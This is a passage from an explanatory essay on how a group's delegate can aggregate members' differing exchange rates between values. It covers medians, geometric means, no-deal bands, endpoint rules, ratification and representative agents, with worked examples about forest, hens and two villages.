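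AHP questions also leave out amounts, so participants judge whether urgency is more important than distance without trading a stated amount of one for a stated amount of the other. Alcorn describes a separate analysis that inferred weights from the existing lung policy and put 81 percent on distance. The weight was so high because the analysts had compared a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and it was far lower over more realistic distances.

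In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found that hospitals had been receiving more organs out of order since the lung score took effect in 2023, according to its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The network's Board then changed the score by emergency action. Patient advocates object in the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the Board moved points to "placement efficiency" against the unanimous view of the Lung Committee. HRSA lists the revised weights for urgency and survival as 23.61 percent each, so these two still trade one for one, and only their rate against efficiency has changed.

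### Three values

The median and the geometric mean both give the federation a usable rate between two values, but with three values, medians can contradict each other. Suppose a sister federation of Dev, Ella and Finn cares about forest, caged hens and hedgerows.

| | Thousand hens per hectare of forest | Kilometres of hedgerow per thousand hens | Kilometres of hedgerow per hectare of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
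| Dev | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Ella | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Finn | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | 2.52 | 2.52 | 6.35 |

Each member's rates are consistent, because the first two numbers in the member's row multiply to the third. The medians are not consistent, because 2 times 2 is 4 but the median in the last column is 8. A company that notices this can get the delegate to accept a series of trades that ends where it started.

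1. The company frees 2.1 thousand hens in return for a hectare of forest. Dev and Ella approve.
2. It plants 4.41 kilometres of hedgerow in return for putting the 2.1 thousand hens back in cages. Ella and Finn approve.
3. It gives back the hectare in return for digging up 7.9 kilometres of hedgerow. Dev and Finn approve.

The federation ends up with the forest and free hens it started with, but 3.49 fewer kilometres of hedgerow. All three members are worse off even though a majority supported every step, and the company can repeat the sequence.

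Geometric means can't be inconsistent in this way. Multiplying the rates in the first two columns and then taking the cube root gives the same result as taking the cube roots first and then multiplying, so 2.52 × 2.52 = 6.35.

A group that prefers medians can make its rates consistent by choosing one value as a yardstick, taking the medians of the two rates that involve it, and calculating the third rate from those two. Dietrich and List call this a premise-based approach and warn that the result depends on which issues serve as premises. For Dev, Ella and Finn, that means the result depends on which value they choose as the yardstick.

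| Yardstick | Thousand hens per hectare | Kilometres of hedgerow per thousand hens | Kilometres of hedgerow per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hedgerow | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Forest | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An offer of 3 thousand hens for a hectare is acceptable if the yardstick is hens or forest, but unacceptable if it is hedgerow. The repair also lets members gain by misreporting again. With hens as the yardstick, Dev could raise the hedgerow rate for a hectare from 4 kilometres to the 8 he wants by claiming to need 4 thousand hens for a hectare instead of 1 thousand.

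Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, propose another repair, picking the consistent set of rates with the smallest total disagreement with the members. They measure disagreement in logarithms, so that double a member's rate is as far off as half of it. With only two values, this rule picks the median. They prove that no other rule of its type does so while keeping the amount of disagreement the same whatever units are chosen. When they measured disagreement by subtraction instead, measuring forest in smaller units changed the rate between gasoline and trash from 1.5 to 2. For Dev, Ella and Finn, however, the logarithmic rule leaves a tie, because all three rows of the yardstick table are equally close to the members' views.

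Conitzer and colleagues left open whether members could gain by misreporting under their rule. Dietrich and List's theorems imply that they sometimes could, whatever tie-break the group adds. The theorems cover any group that judges three or more issues where the answers to some constrain the answers to others, as exchange rates between three values do. No rule for such a group can meet all of these conditions:

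- It accepts any consistent set of judgments from each member.
- It always produces a consistent result.
- It treats members alike.
- It favours neither side when the group splits between two sets of judgments.
- It never lets a member pull the group's answer on any issue towards their own by misreporting.

The median breaks the second condition, and the geometric mean breaks the last. When one member adopts another's rate, the geometric mean can move away from that rate. If Chloe adopted Ben's rate of 4, the original federation's geometric mean would fall from 4 to 2.52.

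The last condition is strict because it counts any influence on a single issue. Dev's false claim about hens would get him the hedgerow price he wants, but it would also move the price in hens further from his own, so he might not bother. He would also need to know roughly what Ella and Finn had said. So a group whose members know little about each other's rates may prefer geometric means to medians, since a company can exploit medians without deceiving anyone.

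The conflict does not arise in groups whose members fall in the same order on every rate, because the same person is in the middle each time and the medians are that person's rates. In the sister federation, however, Ella is in the middle on the first rate, Finn on the second and Dev on the third.

Consistent rates can still commit the delegate to a package that every member dislikes, just as rates chosen at separate meetings can. If Ana and Chloe take the geometric mean of their rates, a hectare of forest and a kilometre of river are each worth 4 thousand hens. Their delegate would then give up both for 9 thousand hens, although each woman wants at least 17 thousand.

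Medians have a similar problem. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman imagine splitting the harm from gasoline into global warming and energy dependence. One voter thinks global warming is as bad as 2 units of trash and energy dependence as bad as 1. A second voter reverses these numbers, and a third chooses 1 for both. The median for each harm is 1, which makes gasoline as bad as 2 units of trash. But two of the three voters think gasoline is as bad as 3 units, so the median would be 3 if they voted on gasoline as a whole. Whoever decides how to divide up the values can therefore change the rate.

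A group's linear exchange rates can commit it to a package that every member dislikes unless they match some weighted sum of the members' utilities. A group that trades three or more values and wants to rule this out has to go back to choosing weights for those utilities.

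## Giving the delegate a range of acceptable deals

Each method so far produces a single exchange rate, but the rates differ. Members who can't agree on a method might reasonably conclude that the federation has no rate yet, and that a delegate who names one is making it up.

The federation can be divided over a deal without being indifferent to it. If it were indifferent to selling a hectare for 5 thousand hens, a slightly better offer would settle the matter, just as 4.1 thousand hens settles it for Ben. But Chloe objects to 5.1 thousand hens just as she objected to 5 thousand, so the federation remains divided. A single rate hides this division. A delegate with a rate of 4 accepts 4.1 thousand hens as readily as 40 thousand, though only two members want the first deal and all three want the second.

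Harsanyi assumes completeness, which means that the group has a view on every pair of prospects. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most doubtful axiom of utility theory, even as a standard for rational people. A group that drops this assumption can let its delegate settle the clear cases and ask the members about the rest.

### Two kinds of range

On a single issue, a range is a set of acceptable outcomes. For example, the federation might let its delegate sign any agreement lasting between 2 and 5 years. A no-deal band is a range of exchange rates, and the delegate may trade only at rates outside it. Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about rates from 1 to 16 thousand hens per hectare, so that is their no-deal band.

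| The company's proposal | The delegate's response |
|---|---|
| Free 17 thousand hens for a hectare | Accept |
| Free 5 thousand hens for a hectare | Ask the members |
| Free 900 hens for a hectare | Refuse |
| Spare a hectare if released from a promise to free 900 hens | Accept |
| Spare a hectare if released from a promise to free 6 thousand hens | Ask the members |

This delegate gives up forest for 16 thousand hens or more, takes forest for 1 thousand or less, and makes no trade that any member dislikes. No series of such trades can leave the federation worse off by every member's judgment, so the company can't exploit the federation with a round trip. The three-step trick that lost Dev, Ella and Finn their hedgerows fails at the first step, because 2.1 thousand hens for a hectare falls between Dev's rate of 1 and Finn's rate of 8.

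The protection disappears if the delegate uses their own judgment within the band. They could sell at 3 thousand hens and buy at 6 thousand, both rates inside the band, and make the same losing round trip as a delegate who averages the rates in two units.

### A set of utility functions

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) extends expected utility theory to people who may be undecided between prospects. Someone who satisfies the other standard axioms behaves as if they had a set of utility functions instead of one. They consider one prospect at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. When the functions disagree about which prospect is better, the person is undecided.

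When there are two values and the functions are linear, each function is equivalent to an exchange rate, and the set to a band of rates. The company's offer of 5 thousand hens scores above zero on Ana's function and below zero on Chloe's, so the federation has no view on it. Ben's function doesn't change the band, because any offer that both Ana and Chloe like also suits him.

The set of functions matters more when there are three values. Suppose Ana and Chloe, whose rates for forest and river are reversed, write a separate band for each value. Both bands run from 1 to 16 thousand hens, so a delegate selling a hectare and a kilometre together would need at least 32 thousand hens to sign without asking, although each woman wants only 17 thousand for the pair. It would be better to tell the delegate to accept any package that raises every member's total score.

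Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended Harsanyi's theorem to undecided members and groups for two reasons. People may be unable to rank some options, and even when they can, others may know only some of their preferences. The second reason applies to any federation that has learned its members' rates from a rough survey.

The main condition, a form of the Pareto condition, is that the group must find one prospect at least as good as another whenever every member does. Under a technical assumption, the group satisfies this condition exactly when each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of members' functions, with one function from each member's set and no negative weights. The assumption holds, for instance, when members agree clearly enough about some pair of prospects. In the federation's case, the condition requires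 every rate in the group's band to lie between 1 and 16.

The theorem doesn't fix how wide the band should be. Danan and colleagues point out that the group's preferences can be so incomplete that it has a view only when all its members agree, which gives the band from 1 to 16. The group's preferences can also be complete when every member is undecided. Between these extremes, a band corresponds to a range of weights. Suppose the federation agrees that its members deserve equal weights but can't decide whether to treat a hen or a hectare as worth the same to everybody. Those two scales gave rates of 7 and 2.29, so the members could instruct the delegate to sell at 7 thousand hens or more, buy at 2.29 thousand or less, and ask about anything in between. Chloe would sometimes lose under this mandate, but only on deals that are acceptable for the group on both scales.

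Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that these rules let a group ignore doubts that all its members share. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe had identical views. Each would refuse to sell a hectare for less than 3 thousand hens, would sell for 6 thousand, and could not decide in between. The Pareto condition would still let the federation adopt a rate of 4. Its delegate would then sell for 5 thousand hens, although no member thought selling at that price was at least as good as keeping the forest.

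To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura add a condition they call Pareto\*, which says that if no member judges one prospect to be at least as good as another, the group must not judge it so either. They prove that, as long as all the members' functions agree in ranking some outcome above another, the condition is equivalent to requiring that, whichever function is picked from each member's set, the group's set contains some weighted sum of those picks. Under both conditions, if the members all share the same set of functions, the group must use exactly that set, so the delegate in the example would have to ask about 5 thousand hens.

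When there are only two values, the two conditions together require the upper end of the group's band to lie between the lowest and highest of the members' upper ends, and its lower end between the lowest and highest of their lower ends. The original Ana, Ben and Chloe are each sure of their rates, so their bands have zero width, at 1, 4 and 16. A single group rate of 4 therefore satisfies both conditions, as does the whole band from 1 to 16. Under Pareto\*, a group must keep the doubts that its members share, but it can still settle a disagreement between members who are each sure.

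### Combining members' ranges

A group that wants a range still needs a rule for deriving it from its members' views. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2026) studies this problem for courts, which often judge conduct by what the community tolerates. Other uses he lists include legislatures delegating authority to agencies, countries negotiating limits on tariffs, and developers checking whether a language model's answers lean further left or right than people find acceptable.

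Suppose the federation has to say how long an agreement with the company may last. Ana would accept anything between 1 and 6 years, Ben between 2 and 3, and Chloe between 4 and 5. If the members voted on each length separately, a majority would accept 2 to 3 years (Ana and Ben) and 4 to 5 years (Ana and Chloe), but only Ana would accept 3 and a half. The delegate could then agree to 3 years or to 4, but not to any length in between.

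Miller's endpoint rules avoid this by setting the two ends separately. The group's lower end is the *p*-th lowest of the members' lower ends, and its upper end is the *q*-th highest of their upper ends. With *p* and *q* both 2, the federation's range runs from 2 to 5 years. An agreement of 3.5 years is then acceptable, even though Ben finds it too long and Chloe finds it too short. The reasoning is that their objections are opposite, and that a majority accepts some shorter agreement and a majority accepts some longer one. To guarantee that the lower end never exceeds the upper, *p* and *q* must total at most one more than the number of members.

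Miller proves that these are the only rules that meet four conditions.

- Anonymity: swapping two members' ranges changes nothing.
- Responsiveness: if members' ranges widen, the group's range doesn't lose anything it contained.
- Continuity: small changes in members' ranges cause only small changes in the group's.
- Ordinal neutrality: relabelling the scale in a way that preserves its order relabels the group's range in the same way, so the rule can use the order of the ends but not the distances between them.

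A group might prefer to average the ends, which gives an agreement of 2.33 to 4.67 years. But averaging breaks ordinal neutrality and rewards exaggeration. If Chloe really wants 4 to 5 years but claims to want 5 to 6, the averaged range becomes 2.67 to 5, and both ends move closer to what she wants. Under the endpoint rule with *p* and *q* at 2, the same claim leaves the lower end at 2 and raises the upper end to 6, further from the 5 she wants than before.

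Miller proves a general version of this. He assumes that each member has a favourite range and likes the group's range less the further its ends are from the ends of that favourite. Any strategyproof rule must then set each end independently of the other, so the problem becomes two separate votes of the kind Moulin studied for single numbers. Endpoint rules are the only rules that are strategyproof, treat members alike and are translation equivariant, meaning that if everyone's range shifts by the same amount, so does the group's. Miller cautions that nobody has yet shown that legislators' preferences over the authority they delegate fit his assumption.

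Translation equivariance suits dates better than exchange rates, which have a natural zero. It becomes reasonable for rates if the federation takes their logarithms first. Doubling every member's rates must then double the group's, as should happen when the federation counts hens in units of 500 instead of 1,000. Inverting the rates is also harmless if the federation swaps *p* and *q*, because the lowest rate in hens per hectare is the highest in hectares per hen.

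### From the unanimous band to the median

To set a no-deal band, the federation can apply an endpoint rule to members' rates, treating each rate as a range of zero width. With *p* and *q* both 1, Ana, Ben and Chloe get a band from 1 to 16. With both at 2, the band shrinks to the median, Ben's rate of 4. Larger groups have more possible bands between these extremes. For example, a board of nine might have rates of 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, and the company's bids for a hectare might be spread evenly over the doublings from 500 to 32 thousand hens, with as many between 1 and 2 thousand as between 8 and 16 thousand.

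| *p* and *q* | No-deal band | Objectors the delegate may override | Share of bids the delegate must refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 0 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 12 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Each row is equivalent to a voting threshold. A delegate working under the third row makes the same trades as a board that needs seven of nine votes to trade in either direction, and the last row is equivalent to majority rule. The two numbers can also differ. With *p* at 4 and *q* at 1, the delegate may acquire forest even if three members object, but may give up forest only if every member agrees.

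Miller calls the rule with *p* and *q* at 1 the most liberal, because an action is permissible if anyone finds it so. That is true for the length of an agreement, where the delegate may sign anything inside the range. For a no-deal band, the same setting is the most restrictive, because the delegate may act only outside the band. It also gives every member a veto, so one board member who names a rate of 1,600 thousand hens stops the delegate from selling any forest without asking. Under the second row, that takes two such members. A board that wants some protection for minorities but can't accept a veto for each member has good reason to pick a row in the middle.

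### Ratification and win-sets

Most real delegates already work under something like a range, because someone at home has to approve what they sign. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels, in which a government bargains with foreigners and its own constituents at the same time. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, the American trade representative in the Tokyo Round, as saying that he had spent as much time negotiating with domestic industry, labour and Congress as with foreign partners. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a win-set.

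The federation's win-set depends on its approval rule. If a majority suffices, the win-set contains every swap that brings at least 4 thousand hens for each hectare. If members must be unanimous, the minimum rises to 16 thousand. A company that can free no more than 10 thousand hens for each hectare could strike a deal under majority approval but not under unanimity. Putnam cites the talks between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands War, in which the two sides reached several tentative agreements that failed for political reasons at home.

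*The Art of Compromise* (Gallego and Scoones, 2005) models a federal and a state government whose legislatures must both ratify any agreement. A party with a majority ratifies anything it prefers to the status quo, but if no party has a majority, an agreement needs the support of the negotiator's party and at least one other. Negotiators know this and propose only what will pass, so ratification limits which deals are proposed but never blocks one. Within those limits, agreements favour the negotiator who is less willing to compromise. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which is seldom true when a group has trouble agreeing on its own exchange rate.

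Putnam's main case, the Bonn summit of 1978, suggests that a win-set can depend on the package offered. West Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan to try for 7 percent growth. In each country a powerful faction already wanted the policy that foreigners demanded, but it was outnumbered. Putnam argues that the faction and foreign pressure together got the policy adopted, and that neither would have been enough alone. Delegates bound by their governments' majority views before the summit would probably have turned the package down, while delegates who could take it home for approval might have got it through.

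The same case shows that relying on referral has a risk, because a delegate with views of their own can use the counterparty to win an argument inside the group. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant about a policy he privately favoured. If the federation's delegate shared Ana's rate, they might encourage the company to offer 5 thousand hens with a deadline, and then present the members with a choice the delegate had arranged.

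### Written mandates

Written mandates often state a range for a single issue. For example, the Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the American president raise or lower existing tariffs by up to 50 percent in agreements with other countries. The president could choose any rate in that range without a vote in Congress on each agreement.

The European Union's mandates are closer to the delegate who asks. Its treaties let the Council of member governments give the European Commission negotiating directives and appoint a committee that the Commission must consult during trade talks. In June 2013 the Council adopted directives for a trade agreement with the United States, which it published in October 2014. They called for ending all tariffs between the two sides, excluded audiovisual services from the chapter on services, and left room for special treatment of the most sensitive products. They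 gave no rate at which the Commission could trade one aim for another, so the hard trade-offs were left to consultation. The talks ended without an agreement, so it is not known whether the member governments would have accepted the deal the Commission could negotiate.

### Tied hands

A delegate with little freedom may get a better deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, claimed that the power to constrain an opponent can depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who sends an agent authorised to pay at most $16,000. If the directors who set that limit can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows it, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling saw the same tactic when union leaders stir up their members before wage talks, so that management believes the leaders couldn't accept less than $2. He also applied it to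 American officials negotiating under a law that Congress won't be back in time to change.

The federation could try this too. If the company would free as many as 30 thousand hens for a hectare and the mandate forbids anything under 25 thousand, the company's best choice is to offer 25 thousand, and even Chloe gains 9 points. But this works only if the company can see the limit, the members can't change it in time, and the company hasn't already committed to a limit of its own. Schelling warned that binding positions can exceed what the other side can concede. If the company's true maximum were 20 thousand hens, the federation would lose a deal that all three members wanted.

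A no-deal band does little to tie anyone's hands, because it tells the delegate to ask. Told that 5 thousand hens is inside the band, the company can simply suggest that the delegate go back to the members, or lobby Ana and Ben directly. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in a buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can go to the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment only moves the negotiation somewhere else. A group that wants the advantage of a firm limit has to give up the right to be asked, at least for the length of the talks. (It might also choose a delegate more stubborn than its members, which raises separate problems.)

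The evidence for the tactic is weaker than its fame suggests. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled seeing the idea at work constantly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, but he was describing his own idea. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that he misrepresented what happened in Cuba and Vietnam, two cases he used as illustrations. The advantage is also less clear when both sides can commit themselves. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who lose something by backing down from their demands. Those who know each other well agree at once, and as the loss from backing down becomes very large, their agreement approaches the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in fixed proportions instead of giving them all to the first to commit. The model also has outcomes in which agreement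 is delayed.

### What a range costs

The most obvious drawback of a wide band is that some deals never happen. Suppose the company offers 10 thousand hens for a hectare, which is worth +9 to Ana, +6 to Ben and −6 to Chloe. The delegate refers the offer to the members, and while they argue, the company finds another site for its barn. If the members need unanimity to answer, the federation will never accept the offer. Delay and deadlock both leave things as they are, which suits Chloe when the company wants to buy forest and Ana when it wants to sell. A wide band therefore favours whoever prefers no deal.

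The delegate will have to ask the members less often if the federation uses each answer to narrow the band. If the members vote to accept 5 thousand hens for a hectare, the upper end of the band falls from 16 to 5, and the delegate can accept a later offer of 6 without asking. If they refuse because they think a hectare is worth more than 5 thousand hens, the lower end rises to 5. But if they refuse only because they couldn't agree, the band stays the same, so they need to tell the delegate why they refused.

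The other drawback is that the company may learn where the band ends. If it would free 30 thousand hens for a hectare and knows that the delegate will sign at 16 thousand, it offers 16 thousand. Chloe then gains nothing, and the company keeps a surplus of 14 thousand hens that better bargaining might have shared. A single rate of 4 would expose the federation even more, since the company could stop at 4 thousand. The end of a band is only the limit of what the delegate may accept, so the mandate should also set a target.

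A limit that the company could easily exceed is better kept secret, but Schelling's tactic of setting a demanding limit works only if the company knows about it. A federation whose rules require it to publish its mandate should set the ends of the band on the assumption that the company will read it.

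## The view that no single agent can stand for the group

A delegate with a no-deal band still speaks for the federation as if it were one person who is undecided about some offers. Many economists doubt that a group's choices match those of any single person, even an undecided one. They call the imagined person whose choices would match the group's a representative agent, and have worked out what members would need to have in common for one to exist. The conditions are very strict when each member gets a separate share of what the delegate wins, but much looser when all the members live with the same outcome, as they do with a forest.

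### When each member gets a separate share

Suppose two villages, Aston and Brook, send one delegate to negotiate compensation from a mining company. Both care about health and schooling, and each runs its own clinic and school. Aston spends 50 percent of any money it gets on health, and Brook spends 80 percent. If the company pays €100,000 and the villages split it evenly, they spend €65,000 on health (25,000 + 40,000). If Aston gets €80,000 and Brook €20,000, they spend only €56,000 (40,000 + 16,000).

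One person with settled tastes wouldn't spend the same sum in two different ways at the same prices, so each split needs its own imaginary chooser, with a different exchange rate. With equal amounts of both goods, someone who always spends 65 percent on health would give up 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 units of schooling for one more unit of health. Someone who always spends 56 percent would give up 1.27. The delegate therefore can't state the villages' rate without knowing which village will get the money.

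In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when the split of income among a group's members doesn't affect the group's total demand. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace the idea back to Antonelli in 1886.

1. If the split doesn't matter, moving a euro from Aston to Brook leaves total spending on health unchanged.
2. Brook must therefore add exactly as much to its health spending as Aston cuts.
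3. This has to hold however much money each village has. Brook's response to an extra euro must match Aston's when Brook is poor and when it is rich, so it can't change as Brook gets richer. The same goes for Aston.
4. Plotted against its money, each village's health spending is therefore a straight line, and both lines have the same slope. They can start at different heights.

Health spending in Aston and Brook rises in a straight line with each village's money, but the slopes are 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose instead that Aston spends €20,000 plus half its money on health, and Brook spends €5,000 plus half its money. Splitting €100,000 evenly then gives health spending of €45,000 + €30,000, and splitting it 80 to 20 gives €60,000 + €15,000. Both add up to €75,000, although the villages still have different tastes. This works only for a limited range of incomes, because if Aston had only €20,000,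 it would have to spend €30,000 on health.

Real households don't seem to meet the condition. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *Gorman revisited*, tested it on 342 Spanish couples, using five quarters of spending on 15 kinds of goods. They set aside 16 couples whose purchases didn't fit any stable preferences. Each of the other 326 was consistent with a straight line on its own, though this test was easy to pass because prices never moved in a way that would reveal a curve. But no common slope fitted all of them. When the researchers sorted the couples by age, schooling, household size and number of children, no common slope fitted within any of the 34 groups that had more than one household. They calculated that even the most favourable sorting would need between 90 and 103 groups for the couples in each group to share a slope.

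Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, found a weaker condition than Gorman's. Gorman's representative agent depends only on the group's total income, while the income of Muellbauer's also reflects how the members' incomes are spread. This allows for curved lines and some differences in taste. Suppose both villages spend a share of 0.9 − 0.1 × ln(income in thousands of euros) on health, so that richer villages spend a smaller share. If they split €100,000 evenly, they spend €50,900 on health in total, and if they split it 80 to 20, they spend €49,000. With the uneven split, the two villages together spend the same share on health as one village with €60,600 would, although their average income is €50,000. The delegate needs only that one figure about the split. But Chiappori and Ekeland warn that such formulas work only when members have similar preferences,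 and a group like that would have less trouble agreeing on a rate.

### When the average is a different type of person

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, studied utilities instead of spending. Economists often give everyone in a model the same type of utility function and let one number vary between people, such as their impatience or dislike of risk. Jackson and Yariv asked when a weighted average of the members' utility functions is also a function of that type, with its own value for that number.

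If members get separate shares, a single agent can represent the group only when everyone's utility is linear in the goods and has the same coefficients. Aston and Brook could have a representative agent only if they already valued health against schooling at the same fixed rate.

If the members share one outcome *x*, the utility of a member with number *a* must have the form

V(x; a) = h(a) × f(x) + g(x)

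where *f* and *g* are the same for everyone. Ana, Ben and Chloe fit this form. Let *f* be the hectares of forest, *g* the thousands of free hens, and *h* the members' rates of 1, 4 and 16. With equal weights, their average utility is 7 × (hectares) + (thousands of hens), which is the utility function of a possible fourth member with a rate of 7.

Several common utility functions fail even this looser test. They include exponential discounting, in which each year of delay cuts a benefit's value by the same percentage, and functions with constant risk aversion, whether relative (for bets on a percentage of what a person has) or absolute (for bets of a fixed size). Suppose two members share the benefit of one sum, and their relative risk aversion is 0.2 and 0.8 at every amount. With equal weights, the relative risk aversion of their average utility falls as the sum grows, from 0.76 at 0.01 units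 to 0.5 at 1 unit and 0.24 at 100 units. When members have separate shares, the theorem also rules out logarithms and every other function in which each extra unit adds less than the last.

A group that shares its outcomes can still have preferences. The average in the last example is a valid utility function, and Jackson and Yariv accept that an average of concave functions (those in which extra units count for less) is itself concave. But these results show that a delegate can't describe such a group by imagining a typical member.

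This problem has practical consequences when choices involve time. Jackson and Yariv showed in 2015 that adding up the utilities of people who discount at different rates produces a group that changes its mind as time passes. Suppose the federation can save either 10 hectares of forest in one year or 14 hectares a year later. Ana cuts the value of forest by half for each year of delay, and Ben cuts it by a tenth. The delegate adds up their utilities with equal weights.

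| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hectares now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 hectares in one year | 7 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| 10 hectares in five years | 0.31 | 5.90 | 6.22 |
| 14 hectares in six years | 0.22 | 7.44 | 7.66 |

Ana always prefers the 10 hectares and Ben always prefers the 14. When the decision is five years off, they jointly choose to wait for the 14, but five years later they want the 10 at once. This happens because Ana's stake in distant decisions shrinks much faster than Ben's, so Ben's preference prevails on those. A company that foresaw this could sign the deal for 14 hectares and later charge the federation for changing it. The federation could refuse to reopen signed deals, but then the patient members would in effect decide everything about the distant future.

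### A representative agent can be wrong about everyone

Even when a representative agent exists, it can mislead. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes an example that Michael Jerison published in 1984. Two people have fixed shares of a total income, and the representative agent is an imaginary chooser who would buy exactly what they buy in total. Both people prefer what they get in one situation to what they get in another, yet the representative agent prefers the second. This can happen because economists infer its preferences from the group's total purchases, which don't show who got what.

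A delegate who worked out the group's rate from its past purchases could therefore turn down a deal that every member wanted, which would break the Pareto condition. Kirman also points out that a representative agent goes out of date when a change affects members differently. If the mining company started paying more to Brook and less to Aston, a delegate relying on the villages' old purchases would underestimate their spending on health. He concludes that economists should abandon the representative agent.

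### When everyone shares one outcome

His objections have much less force in the federation's case. Suppose there are 1,000 hectares of forest and 1 million free hens, and that Ana and Ben have the villages' tastes. Ana's utility is 0.5 × ln(forest) + 0.5 × ln(hens), and Ben's is 0.8 × ln(forest) + 0.2 × ln(hens). At these amounts Ana's rate is 1 thousand hens per hectare and Ben's is 4 thousand, as before. With equal weights, their average utility is

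0.65 × ln(forest) + 0.35 × ln(hens)

In the villages, the figure fell from 65 percent to 56 when Aston got most of the money. That can't happen with the forest, because Ana and Ben both live with the whole forest and nobody can give Ana 80 percent of it. Once the federation fixes the weights in Harsanyi's sum, that sum is a stable group preference, so one imaginary chooser can stand for the group.

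The group's rate changes with the amounts, as the rate of a single member with logarithmic utility does, so any stated figure still holds only for small deals. The rate is 0.65/0.35 times the number of hens (in thousands) divided by the number of hectares. That is 1.86 thousand hens per hectare at the start, and it would be 2.48 after a swap of 100 hectares for 200 thousand hens.

If members compensate each other for deals, they again divide part of the outcome, and the villages' problem can return. Chiappori and Ekeland describe an exception. If an extra euro always adds the same utility to every member, the group still chooses like one person, because members disagree only about who gets the money.

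### Weights that shift

The reply depends on the weights staying fixed, and in many groups they don't. Chiappori and Ekeland model group choice assuming only efficiency, meaning that the group never chooses an outcome if every member would prefer another one it could afford. Such a group always acts as if maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the weights can change with prices and income. The group behaves like a single chooser if the weights stay constant, but if they change, it has no fixed rate between two values, even though each of its decisions is efficient.

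Evidence from families fits this model. If a couple chose like one person, it wouldn't matter whether the state paid a benefit to the wife or the husband, but Chiappori and Ekeland report strong evidence that it does. They also cite tests of a rule about prices. If a single chooser is compensated for lost purchasing power, a rise in the price of coffee changes their purchases of tea by as much as an equal rise in the price of tea changes their purchases of coffee. Families with more than one adult clearly break this rule, while people living alone don't seem to. Couples break it only in the limited way that a shift of weight between two people would allow. The model suits families best because it assumes that members know each other well and hide nothing, whereas a federation's members may hide a good deal.

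A group that changes its members' weights while it bargains can end up worse off. Suppose the federation starts with a rate of 7 thousand hens per hectare, which comes from equal weights when a thousand hens counts as 1 point for everybody. The delegate gives up 6.5 thousand hens to save a hectare. Ana's branch then grows and the federation doubles her weight, which lowers the rate to 5.5 thousand (22 points per hectare divided by 4 points per thousand hens). The delegate now gives up a similar hectare for 6 thousand hens. Each trade suits the weights at the time, but together they leave the federation with 500 fewer hens and no more forest. Fixing the weights until the talks end would prevent this loss, though Ana's new members would have to wait until then to be counted.

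### The voting rule makes its own chooser

A group may vote on each deal without ever choosing weights. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, work out which single decision-maker such a group would resemble. They turn each member's utility into a probability of approving a project, since people sometimes misjudge projects, and combine these probabilities according to the group's decision rule. They then find the utility function that would make one person approve projects as often as the group does.

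A group's utility depends on its approval rule and is usually not an average of its members' utilities. In a group of two, if both members must approve, the group's utility stays close to the lower of their utilities, or to their sum when both are negative. If either member can approve alone, it stays close to the higher, or to the sum when both are positive. In one example, two members judge a project that pays *x*. One has a utility of 5 + *x* and the other −5 + 3*x*, and each approves when their own utility is positive, apart from mistakes. The group then considers a bet that pays either 10 or −10.

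| | Both must approve | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Sure payment worth as much as an even bet | −2.5 | +4.4 |
| Chance of winning that the single chooser needs | 73% | 11% |
| Chance of winning needed if the members vote on the bet | 58% | 25% |

The first two rows show Csaszar and Eklund's results. The same two people look cautious under one rule and reckless under the other. The researchers add that an AI system with a vote would be one more member, and its effect on the group's appetite for risk would depend on whether it acted as a gatekeeper or could approve projects alone.

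They conclude that an organisation can be analysed as one actor if we choose its utility function carefully. The last row of the table counts against this. Both members have straight-line utilities, so they care only about the bet's average payoff. The first approves if the average is above −5, which requires a 25 percent chance of winning, and the second approves if it is above 1.67, which requires 58 percent. The single chooser would instead need 11 and 73 percent. The function that matches the group's votes on sure payoffs therefore fails to match its votes on gambles, and no other expected-utility function would match both. If a federation lets its members vote on risky deals, no single agent can stand for it on those deals, even though all its members share the same forest.

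## When members disagree about facts as well as values

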